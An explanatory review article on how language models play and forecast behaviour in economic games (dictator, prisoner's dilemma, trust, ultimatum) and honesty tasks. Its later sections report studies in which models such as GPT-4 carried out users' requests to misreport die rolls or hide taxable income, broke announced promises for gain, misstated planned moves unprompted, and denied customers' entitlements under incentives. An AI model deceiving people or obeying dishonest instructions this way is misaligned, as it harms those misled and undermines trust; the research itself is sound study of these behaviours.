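GPT-4's optimism may plausibly come from its training text, because people are optimistic too. *Humans expect generosity* describes experiments in which participants guessed how much a dictator would give. The most common guess was an equal split, and only about 10–15% of participants expected the dictator to give nothing. A model trained on text by people with these expectations would learn them even without human feedback. But the comparison is loose, because each participant guessed a single gift, while GPT-4 estimated a whole distribution. Someone who thinks a third of dictators keep everything could still sensibly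 guess that a particular dictator would give 4 dollars out of 10.

Researchers could separate these explanations by running the same experiments on one model before and after post-training. If the base model already forecasts 42%, the error comes from the pretraining text. If the base model forecasts something near 31% and the assistant forecasts 42%, the error comes from post-training. Both could well contribute, in which case the change in the forecast would measure the effect of post-training.

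A base model may not answer a question about 1,000 people, so researchers would have to read probabilities from both the base model and its fine-tuned version, as Shapira and colleagues did. To show that human feedback in particular was responsible, they would also need to test the version trained on example answers but not yet on people's preferences.

### What newer models do

The published version of the study, *A publicly available benchmark for assessing large language models' ability to predict* (Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol, 2025), added GPT-4o and turned 106 of the instructions into a public test, which none of the four chatbots passed. Like GPT-4, GPT-4o recognised the three groups of dictators but expected too little self-interest and too much altruism. The summary no longer includes the claim that the models underestimate equal splitting, so that part of the earlier finding may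 be less secure than the rest.

The best evidence on models newer than GPT-4o comes from *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its human data came from MobLab, a platform on which tens of thousands of people have played economic games. *BehaviorBench* scored each model by its Wasserstein distance from the human results. This is the average distance you would have to move people along a scale from 0 to 100 to turn the model's distribution into the real one, so 0 is a perfect match.

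In the main test, the model read "You are a player who is playing an economics game" and had to say how it would like to divide 100 dollars. Huang and colleagues call this simulating behaviour, but it is a choice question. All nine proprietary models got exactly the same score in the dictator game, 25.8. Nine models from three companies would hardly match to a decimal place unless each gave the same amount almost every time. For a model that always gives $g$, the distance is just the average gap between $g$ and what each of $n$ people gave,

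$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |h_i - g|.$$

If half of all people kept everything and half split equally, a model that always gave 50 would score 25. An equal split is therefore a likely candidate for the amount given, though the score alone doesn't prove it. Whatever the amount was, nine identical dictators poorly represent a human population in which a third keep everything.

Huang and colleagues also asked the models to forecast the whole population's distribution in one reply. The table gives average distances for nine roles in seven games, including the dictator game.

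| Model | Tally of the model's own choices | Stated forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.7 | 8.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.9 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.5 | 9.7 |
| Centaur-70B | 16.9 | 32.3 |

The four general-purpose models' forecasts were about three to four times closer to real behaviour than their own play. These models evidently contain a good deal of information about people that they don't use when they answer for themselves. Centaur-70B's own play was closer to real behaviour than its forecast. This makes sense because its developers trained it further on records of people's choices in psychology experiments, which taught it to act like a participant rather than describe a population.

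These results don't show whether the models are still too optimistic about how much people give. A Wasserstein distance has no sign, so a forecast 6 points too high scores the same as one 6 points too low. The averages also combine the dictator game with games about risk and guessing numbers, and the paper doesn't report a separate forecast score for dictators.

The models' predictions for the dictator game improved when the prompt included a particular player's earlier choices. With the player's earlier rounds of the same game, GPT-5.4's distance fell from 25.8 to 2.1 and Claude Opus 5's fell to 3.2, though a model could do this well by copying the player's last gift. With only the player's choices in other games, the distances were 5.9 and 8.1, still a large improvement. But the two models missed individual players' gifts by more than 20 points on average, so they reproduced the mix of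 generous and selfish people without accurately predicting who was generous and who was selfish.

### Forecast and gift from the same model

Several studies have had models play the dictator themselves. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) found that GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models gave more than people did. In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) tested ten leading models with stakes of different sizes. Four were consistently more generous than people and two were consistently less so. Whether the other four were more or less generous depended on the stake. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025), which gave models the instructions used in human experiments, reports that small changes to the prompt can significantly change what a model decides.

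GPT-4's forecasts don't show how much other companies' models expect people to give, so they can't be combined with these gifts to measure whether those models are more generous than they expect people to be. Suppose a model from another company gives away half its money. That is about 8 points more than the 42.4% GPT-4 forecast for people, but the other model might itself forecast 30%, which would put its gift 20 points above its forecast, or 55%, which would put its gift 5 points below. Differences between the two companies' training could easily account for more than 8 points.

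The prompts don't match either. GPT-4's 42.4% is an average over 94 sets of instructions, and its forecasts ranged from 17.5% to 80% across them. The dictator prompt in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) is a few lines long. It calls the model "a decision maker" and asks for a whole number of dollars out of 100. Even for a single model, a forecast from the first kind of prompt would not be comparable with a gift from the second.

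No published study appears to report both a forecast and a gift for the same model in the dictator game. Huang and colleagues come closest. They asked their models both kinds of question about the same games, but they report the forecasts only as an average. Researchers could easily run the experiment with the 106 public sets of instructions. Each model would answer every set twice, once to predict what 1,000 people would give and once to choose its own gift, and the forecasts could be scored against the existing results from real people. Each question would need to be repeated enough times, because a single reply per experiment is probably too noisy to show which versions move a model's gift and its forecast together.

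## Cooperation and trust: how models play and what they expect of their partners

In a prisoner's dilemma or a trust game, unlike in a dictator game, a player's payoff also depends on what the partner does. Someone who cooperates may be kind, or may expect the partner to cooperate too. To tell which, researchers need to know what the player expects the partner to do as well as what the player chooses. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, collected both from GPT-4o in a single reply.

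The human results come from van Leeuwen and Alger's laboratory experiment, described in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions* (2023). At Tilburg University in the Netherlands, 136 people played 18 games, made up of six payoff versions each of a sequential prisoner's dilemma (in which the second player sees the first player's move), a simplified trust game and a simplified ultimatum game. For each game, they stated what they would do in either role and guessed what percentage of the others would do the same. Each point was worth 17 eurocents, and accurate guesses also earned points.

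Lu and colleagues ran GPT-4o through the same 18 games 50 times, with a new conversation for each game. They told it that each point was worth 50 cents and that it should choose whatever would maximise its points. GPT-4o had to reply with a short string of numbers, decisions first and guesses last, which left it no room to reason.

### One prisoner's dilemma, move by move

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 45 points if both cooperate and 15 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the cooperator 10. The table shows how often people and GPT-4o cooperated at each stage of this game, and how often they expected others to.

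| Decision | People did | People expected | GPT-4o did | GPT-4o expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate as first player | 18% | 33% | 94% | 50% |
| Cooperate after the partner cooperated | 15% | 20% | 90% | 63% |
| Cooperate after the partner defected | 10% | 13% | 2% | 32% |

GPT-4o's expectations can't explain the middle row, because a second player who has seen the partner cooperate has nothing left to predict. Cooperating earns that player 45 points and defecting earns 90. GPT-4o cooperated in 90% of its answers, despite the instruction to maximise its points. Cooperating didn't maximise the combined total either, since the total is 90 points if the second player cooperates and 100 if they defect. GPT-4o gave up 45 points to give its partner 35 more, which left both with the same amount.

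As first player, GPT-4o might have cooperated because it expected 63% of partners to return the favour. Its own guesses imply these average earnings:

$$\text{cooperate: } 0.63 \times 45 + 0.37 \times 10 \approx 32, \qquad \text{defect: } 0.32 \times 90 + 0.68 \times 15 = 39.$$

A selfish player with GPT-4o's expectations would therefore defect. By the same calculation, defecting would score about one point more in two of the other five versions, and cooperating would score more in the remaining three. High expectations could explain some of GPT-4o's opening moves, but it cooperated at least 94% of the time in all six versions, including those where its own guesses implied that defecting would score more.

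Lu and colleagues also summarised the choices with a formula for what a player wants. In simplified form,

$$u = \pi_{\text{own}} - \alpha \max(0,\ \pi_{\text{other}} - \pi_{\text{own}}) - \beta \max(0,\ \pi_{\text{own}} - \pi_{\text{other}}),$$

where each $\pi$ is a player's points, $\alpha$ measures dislike of being behind and $\beta$ dislike of being ahead. (The full formula adds a moral term for what the player would earn if both players followed the same strategy.) They estimated $\beta$ at 0.61 for GPT-4o and 0.24 for people. A second player who defects against a cooperator finishes 80 points ahead, so by this formula defecting is worth $90 - 0.61 \times 80 \approx 41$ to GPT-4o, less than the 45 from cooperating. With the human estimate, defecting is worth about 71. Lu and colleagues present these numbers as a compact description of behaviour and not as evidence of what goes on inside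 the model.

### Expectations in all three games

The next table averages the six versions of each game.

| Decision | People did | People expected | GPT-4o did | GPT-4o expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemma: cooperate first | 30% | 33% | 97% | 53% |
| Dilemma: cooperate after cooperation | 31% | 28% | 98% | 67% |
| Dilemma: cooperate after defection | 6% | 11% | 2% | 33% |
| Trust: send the money | 44% | 42% | 97% | 59% |
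| Trust: share the proceeds | 33% | 28% | 95% | 64% |
| Ultimatum: offer an equal split | 51% | 50% | 96% | 61% |
| Ultimatum: accept an unequal split | 91% | 83% | 92% | 63% |

GPT-4o hardly reacted to the payoffs. The share of people who sent money in the trust game ranged from 18% to 62% depending on the version, while GPT-4o's rate stayed between 94% and 100%. Raising the value of a point to 5,000 dollars made little difference. GPT-4o reacted most clearly in the ultimatum game, where it accepted nearly every offer of 20 points or more out of 100 but only 54% of offers of 15, compared with 81% for people.

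In the trust game, GPT-4o's optimism does give it a selfish reason to send money. In one version, each player gets 30 points if the trustor keeps the money. If the trustor sends it, the trustee can either share, so that each gets 50, or take 80 and leave the trustor 20. GPT-4o expected 60% of trustees to share, which would make sending worth 38 points on average, more than the 30 from keeping the money. Only 27% of people shared, so sending was worth about 28. But GPT-4o also shared 95% of the time as trustee, when sharing left it with 30 fewer points and it had no partner's behaviour to predict. These rates deserve slightly less weight than the others because the trust-game prompt in the appendix is contradictory about which opening move ends the game.

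GPT-4o may have made equal offers in the ultimatum game partly out of prudence. A proposer who offers 40 points keeps 60 if the responder accepts and gets 10 if the responder refuses. GPT-4o expected 72% of responders to accept, which would give the proposer an average of 46 points, less than the certain 50 from an equal split. In fact, 96% of people accepted, which raises the average to 58.

Taken as forecasts of human behavior, most of GPT-4o's predictions were too optimistic. It predicted that 67% would return cooperation, more than twice the real figure, and that a third would cooperate with someone who had just defected. But people accept ultimatum offers much more readily than it predicted. Lu and colleagues didn't specify who "the other subjects" were, so GPT-4o may not have been predicting the behavior of people alone.

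The low rate of cooperation after defection depends on the wording of the instructions. When Lu and colleagues replaced their adapted instructions with those written for people in the laboratory, GPT-4o cooperated after defection 95% of the time and chose the cooperative or accepting option in at least 92% of answers for all seven decisions. This might reflect extreme generosity or just a habit of writing 1, since 1 stood for that option in every decision. With the adapted instructions, GPT-4o distinguished a cooperator from a defector, though its usual pattern (1, 1, 0) was also the first sample answer in the prompt.

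Even when Lu and colleagues told GPT-4o to be purely self-interested, it reciprocated cooperation almost every time. Further training on 400 worked examples of selfish play stopped this.

### Models that reason before answering

Lu and colleagues gave the same games to o3-mini and o4-mini, small OpenAI models that reason step by step before answering. On average, neither cooperated, sent money, shared or offered an equal split more than 2% of the time, and both accepted every ultimatum offer. Either selfishness or obedience could explain this, since the models were told to maximise points. In the whistleblower study, where reporting carried no penalty for the model, o3-mini's own choices had mostly matched its answers about what was right.

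The reasoning models expected little cooperation or sharing from others. o3-mini forecast that 6% of players would return cooperation and 3% of trustees would share, but about a third of people did each. GPT-4o had been too optimistic about people.

In both models, however, the forecast tends to fall between what people did and what the model did itself (for five of the seven decisions with GPT-4o and all seven with o3-mini). For cooperating first, the human rate was 30%. GPT-4o forecast 53% and its own rate was 97%, while o3-mini forecast 11% and its own rate was 1%. A model's own inclination may influence what it expects of other players. Or the forecasts may follow the decisions simply because they come later in the same reply, in which case asking for them in a separate conversation would weaken the link.

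*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested the effect of reasoning more broadly. Li and Shirado compared four pairs of models, each with one model that answers directly and a counterpart that reasons first, and ran each model 100 times in six games. Unlike Lu and colleagues, they did not tell the models to maximise points. Three of the games measure giving or cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player has 100 points and either keeps them or gives them to the partner, who receives double. In the public goods game, four players each have 100 points and either keep them or put them into a pot that doubles.

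| Model | Share given as dictator | Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | Contributed to the public good |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.6% | 95% | 96% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42.0% | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.3% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 29.7% | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48.8% | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 27.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0% | 100% | 99% |
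| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 32.1% | 96% | 93% |

Every reasoning model gave and cooperated less than its non-reasoning counterpart, but the size of the drop varied widely. In the prisoner's dilemma, DeepSeek-V3 already defected 97% of the time without explicit reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still cooperated 96% of the time when it did reason explicitly. The Claude pair in the table best isolates the effect of reasoning, because it compares the same model with reasoning switched on and off. The other pairs may differ in other ways too.

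Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o reason by writing out a list of steps before choosing in the public goods game. With 15 steps, its contribution rate fell from 96% to 33%, and most of the fall came with the first five or six. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again cut cooperation by more than half. In one run, GPT-4o ended its list with an instruction to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", which nobody had asked for.

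Reasoning sometimes brought a model's average behavior closer to people's. In the dictator game, three of the four reasoning models gave between 28% and 32%, near the human average of 28%. But DeepSeek-R1 gave almost the same amount every time, whereas people's gifts vary widely. In the other two games, nearly all the models' rates were close to either 0% or 100%, which is rare in human populations.

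The remaining three games measure punishment, such as giving up 6 points to take 30 from someone who has taken points from a third person. GPT-4o did this 98% of the time and o1, a reasoning model, 59%. Reasoning also reduced punishment in Gemini, but the DeepSeek and Claude reasoning models punished more in some games and less in others. Reasoning consistently reduced cooperation in these models, while its effect on punishment depended on the model family and the game.

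Cooperation was Option A in both the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, so a bias toward the first option could have inflated the cooperation rates. That bias can't fully explain them, because GPT-4o chose Option A only 13% of the time when it meant punishing a partner who had failed to give. In the dictator game, where it had to name a number instead of choosing between options, it split the points equally in 99% of runs.

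Li and Shirado then put GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four for ten rounds and told them after each round what the others had chosen. Groups of GPT-4o alone earned 3,932 points, and groups of o1 alone earned 740. (These figures seem to be the group's combined gain over what its members would have had by keeping everything, which can't exceed 4,000.) In mixed groups, GPT-4o contributed less over time and o1 somewhat more, and contributions in a group with two of each model settled below 50%. GPT-4o's generosity towards an unknown partner therefore shrinks when it is told that others are free-riding.

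The title echoes a 2012 study by David Rand and colleagues, who found that people who decided quickly contributed more than those who took their time. Psychologists still dispute that result. Li and Shirado suggest that human feedback rewards models for cooperative answers, and that reasoning methods come partly from programs built to beat opponents at poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. Their experiments don't test either idea. In *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, Teo (2026) proposes that models retrieve textbook solutions to famous games from their training text. This fits o3-mini well but not GPT-4o, whose answers were about as far from the textbook solution as they could be.

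### Small open models and human cooperation rates

Neither GPT-4o nor the reasoning models cooperated at close to human rates. Some researchers have looked for a better match among small open models, which anyone can download and run. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) compared three of them with more than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona. The visitors had played 121 two-player games that differed only in two payoffs. Whatever the partner does, a selfish player does better by defecting in 25 of the games (the prisoner's dilemma) and by cooperating in another 25.

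People cooperated 48.0% of the time across all the games. Llama 3.1 8B cooperated 40.2% of the time, Qwen2.5 7B 56.8% and Mistral 7B 72.2%. Llama and Qwen were about equally close to the human average, but Llama's pattern of cooperation across the 121 games resembled the human one, while Qwen kept close to the Nash equilibrium, the combination of choices from which neither player can gain by changing only their own move.

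When the researchers asked Llama for a bare answer, its cooperation looked almost random. It matched the human pattern only after they guided it through a series of reasoning steps and used Qwen to filter the responses for sound logic. They already had the human results, so some of the fit may come from choosing a procedure that produced it. The researchers have also preregistered predictions for new games, and human results for those games would be a fairer test.

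Guided reasoning made Llama play more like people here, but it made GPT-4o less cooperative in Li and Shirado's experiment. The two results are compatible because reasoning makes a model take the payoffs into account, and these often favour cooperation in the 121 games but never do in a public goods game played once.

The other recent attempt, *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026), mostly failed. It had five small open models play 100 rounds, either with a fixed partner or with partners who supposedly changed. People in an earlier experiment cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% with changing ones, since there is less point in building trust with someone you won't meet again. Qwen2.5 7B cooperated in every round of both conditions. Gemma's cooperation fell only from 93% to 88%, while Phi's rose from 28% to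 50%. The study is small, with one trial per model and condition and no significance tests, but the drop of nearly 28 points in people is large enough that a good simulation should reproduce at least some of it.

The same Qwen model that stayed near the Nash equilibrium in Cera Palatsi and colleagues' games always cooperated in Gao and Raffo's, although defecting is the better move in any single round. Playing repeated rounds may explain part of this. The answer format probably matters too, because Gao and Raffo required a single letter, B or Y, with no reasoning. B always meant cooperation, so Qwen's answers may have reflected a preference for that letter more than a decision to cooperate.

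### How far this holds for the models of 2026

Across these studies, most of the models that cooperated far more than people answered directly, without reasoning first. These included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and several small open models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated far more than people even when it reasoned. Most of the other reasoning models defected, even when nobody had told them to maximise points.

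None of these experiments included a model released in 2026. Leading models now usually reason before they answer, and if the pattern from 2025 still held, most of them would play selfishly. But the nine proprietary models that Huang and colleagues tested, some of them from 2026, probably all split the money equally in the dictator game.

However, an equal split in the dictator game is poor evidence that a model will cooperate in other games. DeepSeek-V3 gave its partner 48.8% of the points as dictator but cooperated in only 3 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas. To learn whether current models cooperate, and whether they do so because they expect others to, researchers would have to run games like Lu and colleagues' 18 again. Ideally, they would drop the instruction to maximise points, swap the labels in half the runs and ask for the forecasts in a separate conversation.

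## Cheating and helping: forecasts and conduct

Unlike all the games so far, experiments on honesty require a selfish player to lie to get more money. In the die-roll task, which Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi published in 2013, each participant rolls a die in private and reports the number, and the experimenter pays them according to that number. In a typical version, reporting a 1 earns one dollar and reporting a 6 earns six. Because the roll is private, someone who rolled a 2 can claim a 6 without risk of being caught.

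### Inferring lies from an average

The experimenter can't tell whether any particular 6 is honest, but can learn a good deal about a group's honesty from its average report. A fair die averages (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6) / 6 = 3.5, so a large honest group should average about 3.5. *The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) gives the example of a group that averages 4.2.

Turning 4.2 into a number of liars takes an assumption about how people lie. Suppose a share $p$ of the group claims a 6 whatever they roll, and everyone else is honest. Then

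$$6p + 3.5(1 - p) = 4.2, \qquad p = \frac{0.7}{2.5} = 0.28.$$

Suppose instead that the liars add only one point to any roll below 6. Five rolls in six are below 6, so a share $q$ of these liars raises the average by $5q/6$. For the average to reach 4.2, $q$ has to be 0.84. The same average therefore fits a group where 28% lie as much as they can and a group where 84% lie a little. The two groups differ in how often they report each number.

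| Group | Reports of 1 | Reports of 2, 3, 4 and 5 (each) | Reports of 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone honest | 17% | 17% | 17% | 3.5 |
| 28% always claim a 6 | 12% | 12% | 40% | 4.2 |
| 84% add one point | 3% | 17% | 31% | 4.2 |

Real groups match neither pattern, because in almost every experiment with a six-sided die, people report a 5 more than one time in six. Some liars must therefore claim a 5 when they could have claimed a 6, perhaps because a 6 looks suspicious or because they don't want to stray too far from the truth.

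The method needs a large group, because ten honest people will average 4.2 or more by luck about one time in nine. With a hundred honest people, this almost never happens.

### How much people lie

Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, pooled 90 studies of this kind, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries, and concluded that people "lie surprisingly little". Some studies used coins and others dice, so the researchers put every average on one scale, where 0 is what an honest group would report and 1 is what a group would report if everybody claimed the top prize. The overall average was 0.234, equivalent to about 4.1 on a six-sided die, which means people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

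Abeler and colleagues found that people's reports did not change as the possible gain rose from a few cents to 50 dollars. No country averaged much above 0.5. When participants reported a long series of coin flips, fewer than 1 in 20 claimed the winning side every time.

It is harder to say how many people lie, because that depends on the set-up. Gerlach and colleagues combined 565 experiments with four kinds of task, including the matrix task, in which people are paid for the number puzzles they claim to have solved. About as many people lie in matrix tasks as in die-roll tasks, but those who lie about a die roll exaggerate much more. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) puts the overall cheating rate in this meta-analysis at around 50%. Rates are lower when the experimenter can see the truth. *On the heterogeneity of people's (dis)honest behavior along two dimensions* (2017) reports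 a task of this kind in which 84.1% of 347 online participants were honest, and nearly all the liars claimed as much as they profitably could.

The published rates may also be skewed. Gerlach and colleagues found substantial evidence of publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish some kinds of results more readily than others, in almost every measure of dishonesty. They also found more lying in laboratory studies than in field studies. Forecasts of "about half" and "about one in six" could each be right for some experiment, so a forecast question has to describe the experiment in detail.

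### When someone else does the lying

The best-known experiments on cheating with language models are about delegation. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) began with simple programs. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and could earn up to 60 cents. When they reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. When a program reported for them, they requested much more cheating if they didn't have to ask for it explicitly. About 75% were honest when they had to tell the program which number to report for each roll, and about half when they chose the data to train it on. When they only had to set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% chose full accuracy.

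To test the language models, 390 people wrote instructions in their own words for an agent who would report the rolls for them. Some instructions were blunt and others coy. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* quotes one participant who told the agent to do the right thing, then added that a bit more money would not make them too sad. The researchers gave the instructions to 975 other people and to GPT-4. The human agents earned 5 cents for each roll they reported as the writer wanted, so refusing to cheat cost them money.

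*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, compares how human and AI agents follow instructions. Both nearly always obeyed a request for honesty. When told to cheat as much as possible, 42% of human agents did so, compared with 93% for GPT-4. With slightly different instructions, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. All four models date from 2023 and 2024.

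The second design was closer to everyday life. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income and paid a 35% tax on the amount they declared. The tax went to the Red Cross. Anyone who declared nothing paid no tax. The table shows what agents did when told to declare nothing.

| Agent | Declared everything | Declared part | Declared nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
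| People | 35% | 39% | 26% |
| GPT-4 | 35% | 4% | 61% |

GPT-4 was more than twice as likely as people to carry out the full request, which is the result Köbis and colleagues emphasise. But in this game at least, it refused outright and stayed completely honest exactly as often as people did. Many human agents compromised by hiding some of the money (middle column), which GPT-4 hardly ever did.

### The wording of a ban

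Köbis and colleagues then tried three warnings on the four models. The mildest was a reminder, based on values the developers profess, that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity. The second was a statement that reporting the die roll inaccurately is a form of dishonesty. The third was a flat prohibition: "you are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances". They put each warning either in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before any conversation, or at the end of the user's message.

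The prohibition at the end of the user's message worked best. GPT-4, the oldest of the four models, became mostly honest under all six combinations. The other three kept cheating in most die-roll cases unless the user's message included the prohibition. In the tax game, any warning in the user's message made every model except Llama mostly honest, but the specific reminder in the system prompt made no significant difference.

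This is a problem for anyone who wants to prevent cheating, since a user who asks a model to cheat won't add a ban on cheating. It also suggests that the models were responding to the most explicit and most recent instruction. A ban directly contradicts the user's request, while a general appeal to integrity only gives the model a reason to be honest.

Asking people not to cheat doesn't fully prevent it either. In *Collective Punishment and Cheating in the Die-Under-the-Cup Task*, the researchers asked participants not to cheat, but the average report in the first round was still above 3.5.

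The experiments by Köbis and colleagues measure obedience to a dishonest user. The user told GPT-4 what to report, and GPT-4 had nothing to gain from a higher number. A model that never lied on its own initiative could still score 93% if it left the moral decision to the user. To find out what models choose themselves, researchers have to give them a reason to mislead someone without telling them to do it.

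### Misleading without an order

No published study appears to have had a language model play the die-roll task for itself. The task would be hard to set up properly because the prompt has to state the roll, so the model can't roll in secret, and because a model has no use for the money. The closest human comparison would be the on-screen version, in which 95% of people were honest.

Other experiments come closer to a free choice. In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025), eight models played two-player games in which they could tell the other player their planned move, and they sometimes misstated it without being told to.

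*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) studies larger groups, in which three to five agents announce their moves and then act. The researchers count how often a model doesn't do what it announced, and conclude that leading models easily break public promises when doing so serves their interest.

That seems to conflict with the idea that a model's choices stay close to what it calls right, but the result should be given less weight. The researchers instructed the model to "make a strategic decision to maximize your outcome". Lu and colleagues gave their models a similar instruction in the prisoner's dilemma, so in both studies a model that looks selfish may only be following instructions. The prompt also contains the model's announcement, so the model may not treat it as its own promise. Finally, the overall rate includes broken promises that left the group no worse off, which the researchers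 also count separately from the selfish ones.

A model may also say something false because it doesn't know better. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) checks for this in a customer-service setting. The researchers first ask the model a neutral question to confirm that it knows what a customer is entitled to, such as a refund. They then give it an incentive to deny the entitlement and have it talk to the customer over several rounds. They ran 112 cases with eighteen models and distinguished lies that arose from the incentive alone from lies the model was explicitly instructed to tell. Lying from the incentive alone varied substantially between model families and kinds of business, so no single rate applies to all language models. Further training on honest answers reduced this lying.

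*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) tests eight language models as advisers in a game based on a classic model of advice by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. The adviser knows a number and sends a message about it to a listener, who then acts. The adviser wants the listener to aim too high by a fixed amount. In theory, a calculating adviser should name only a range, because the listener would not trust anything more exact. Instead, over nearly 40,000 calls, the language models by default stated the true number plus the fixed amount. If the truth was 40 and the adviser wanted the listener to aim 10 too high, the message was 50.

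A trusting listener would be off by 10. A listener who has noticed the pattern can subtract 10 and recover the true value, so the exaggeration gains the adviser nothing. The adviser is like the timid die-roller who always adds one point. The stronger reasoning models could work out the vague strategy when the researchers told them how many ranges to use, but they usually did worse with it than with the exaggeration. The experiment therefore can't show what these models would do when vagueness benefits them.

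### Do models know how often people cheat?

None of these experiments tested a model's forecasts. The closest is a side analysis in which Köbis and colleagues had GPT-4 classify each set of die-roll instructions as honest or dishonest. GPT-4 judged 26% of them dishonest, and human raters judged 40% dishonest. Based on what the people who wrote the instructions said they had wanted the agent to report, 25% were dishonest.

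GPT-4 agreed closely with the writers, who may have judged themselves too favorably. If they did, its agreement with them would fit its overly generous forecasts for the dictator game, but the raters may equally have been too suspicious. Interpreting an instruction is also a different task from predicting how many people will write one like it.

No published study appears to have asked a model to forecast cheating rates in the die-roll task or similar tasks and compared its forecasts with what people did. This is surprising, because few kinds of moral behaviour have such good data.

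### Helping a stranger

Helping is harder to measure, because a researcher has to stage a need for help. In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom from separate rooms. Each student heard a recording of what seemed to be another participant having a seizure. Of the students who believed they alone could hear it, 85% went for help before the seizure ended. The figure was 62% for those who believed one other student was listening and 31% for those who believed four others were.

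The result is famous as proof that crowds don't help, but it supports two quite different forecasts. Suppose five real bystanders each had a 31% chance of helping and decided independently. The chance that at least one would help is

$$1 - (1 - 0.31)^5 \approx 0.84,$$

almost the same as with a single bystander. "Will a given witness help?" and "will the victim get help?" are both forecast questions about the same emergency, and the right answers are 31% and 84%.

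In a 2019 study, Alain Cohn and colleagues had assistants hand in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at the front desks of hotels, banks, museums and other places in 40 countries, and counted how many employees wrote to the owner. When the wallet held no money, 40% did, and when it held about 13 dollars, 51% did. In three of the countries, the researchers also tried wallets holding about 94 dollars, and 72% of employees wrote to the owner. Neither members of the public nor professional economists had predicted that more money would make people more honest.

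### The missing experiment

Researchers could easily test a model's cheating forecasts directly against Abeler and colleagues' collection of 429 experimental conditions, each with a known average report. They could give the model the instructions for each condition and ask how many of 1,000 participants would report each number. In a separate conversation, they would tell the same model that it had rolled a 2 and ask what it reports. In a third, they would ask what a participant ought to report. The forecasts could be checked against the known averages, and comparing the three sets of answers would show whether the model's own choice is closer to its forecast or to its idea of what is right.

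Lying barely changes with the stakes and varies only moderately between countries, so a forecaster who answered 4.1 every time would have a small average error without understanding what affects lying. A fair test would need conditions in which the amount of lying differs more, such as private rolls and rolls on a screen. Varying the stakes is still useful for catching models that predict far more lying for 50 dollars than for 50 cents, which rely on the common but false assumption that people lie much more when the prize is larger.

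The wallet study would be a similar test for helping, but the main difficulty is that its result is well known. A model that reasoned as most people do would predict that employees are more likely to keep the fuller wallets. One that predicted the opposite might understand people better than the economists did, or its training data might have included the study, which newspapers around the world reported. The seizure experiment is also widely known, since it appears in most introductory psychology textbooks. A high score on either would show that the model had learned the published results, but very little about how well it would predict a new case.

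Researchers could test models on unpublished results, as some have done for social-science experiments in general. They could also change a familiar task so that the remembered answer is wrong. In a die-roll task, for example, reporting a 3 could earn the most money and reporting a 6 nothing. People would presumably report too many 3s, but a model that had only memorised the usual excess of 5s and 6s would forecast that excess again. An online experiment with a few hundred participants could show what people do.

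Recalling published findings is not a reliable way to forecast dishonesty. Research on the subject has had a series of fraud allegations and retractions in recent years, some involving widely reported findings. Models are trained on press coverage of the original results as well as the retractions, so a model that forecasts from memory could predict an effect that never existed.

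## Forecasts of the results of social-science experiments

In a study published in *Nature* in July 2026, Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt, Isaias Ghezae and Robb Willer had GPT-4 predict 469 effects measured in 70 survey experiments from the United States, with 119,330 participants. Many of the experiments were published only after GPT-4's training data ended, so it couldn't have recalled their results. This let the researchers separate forecasting from memory. All 70 experiments used nationally representative samples and were preregistered, meaning the original researchers had put their plans on record before collecting data.

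In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign participants to read different texts and then ask everyone the same questions. Essentially all of the 469 effects are therefore differences in what people say rather than in what they do, such as keeping or returning a wallet.

### From simulated answers to a predicted effect

GPT-4 received the text of one condition, the answer scale and a profile of a fictional participant, and estimated how that person would answer. According to taz's *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?*, the profile gave age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and political outlook. The researchers repeated this with many profiles under each condition and compared the simulated answers between conditions.

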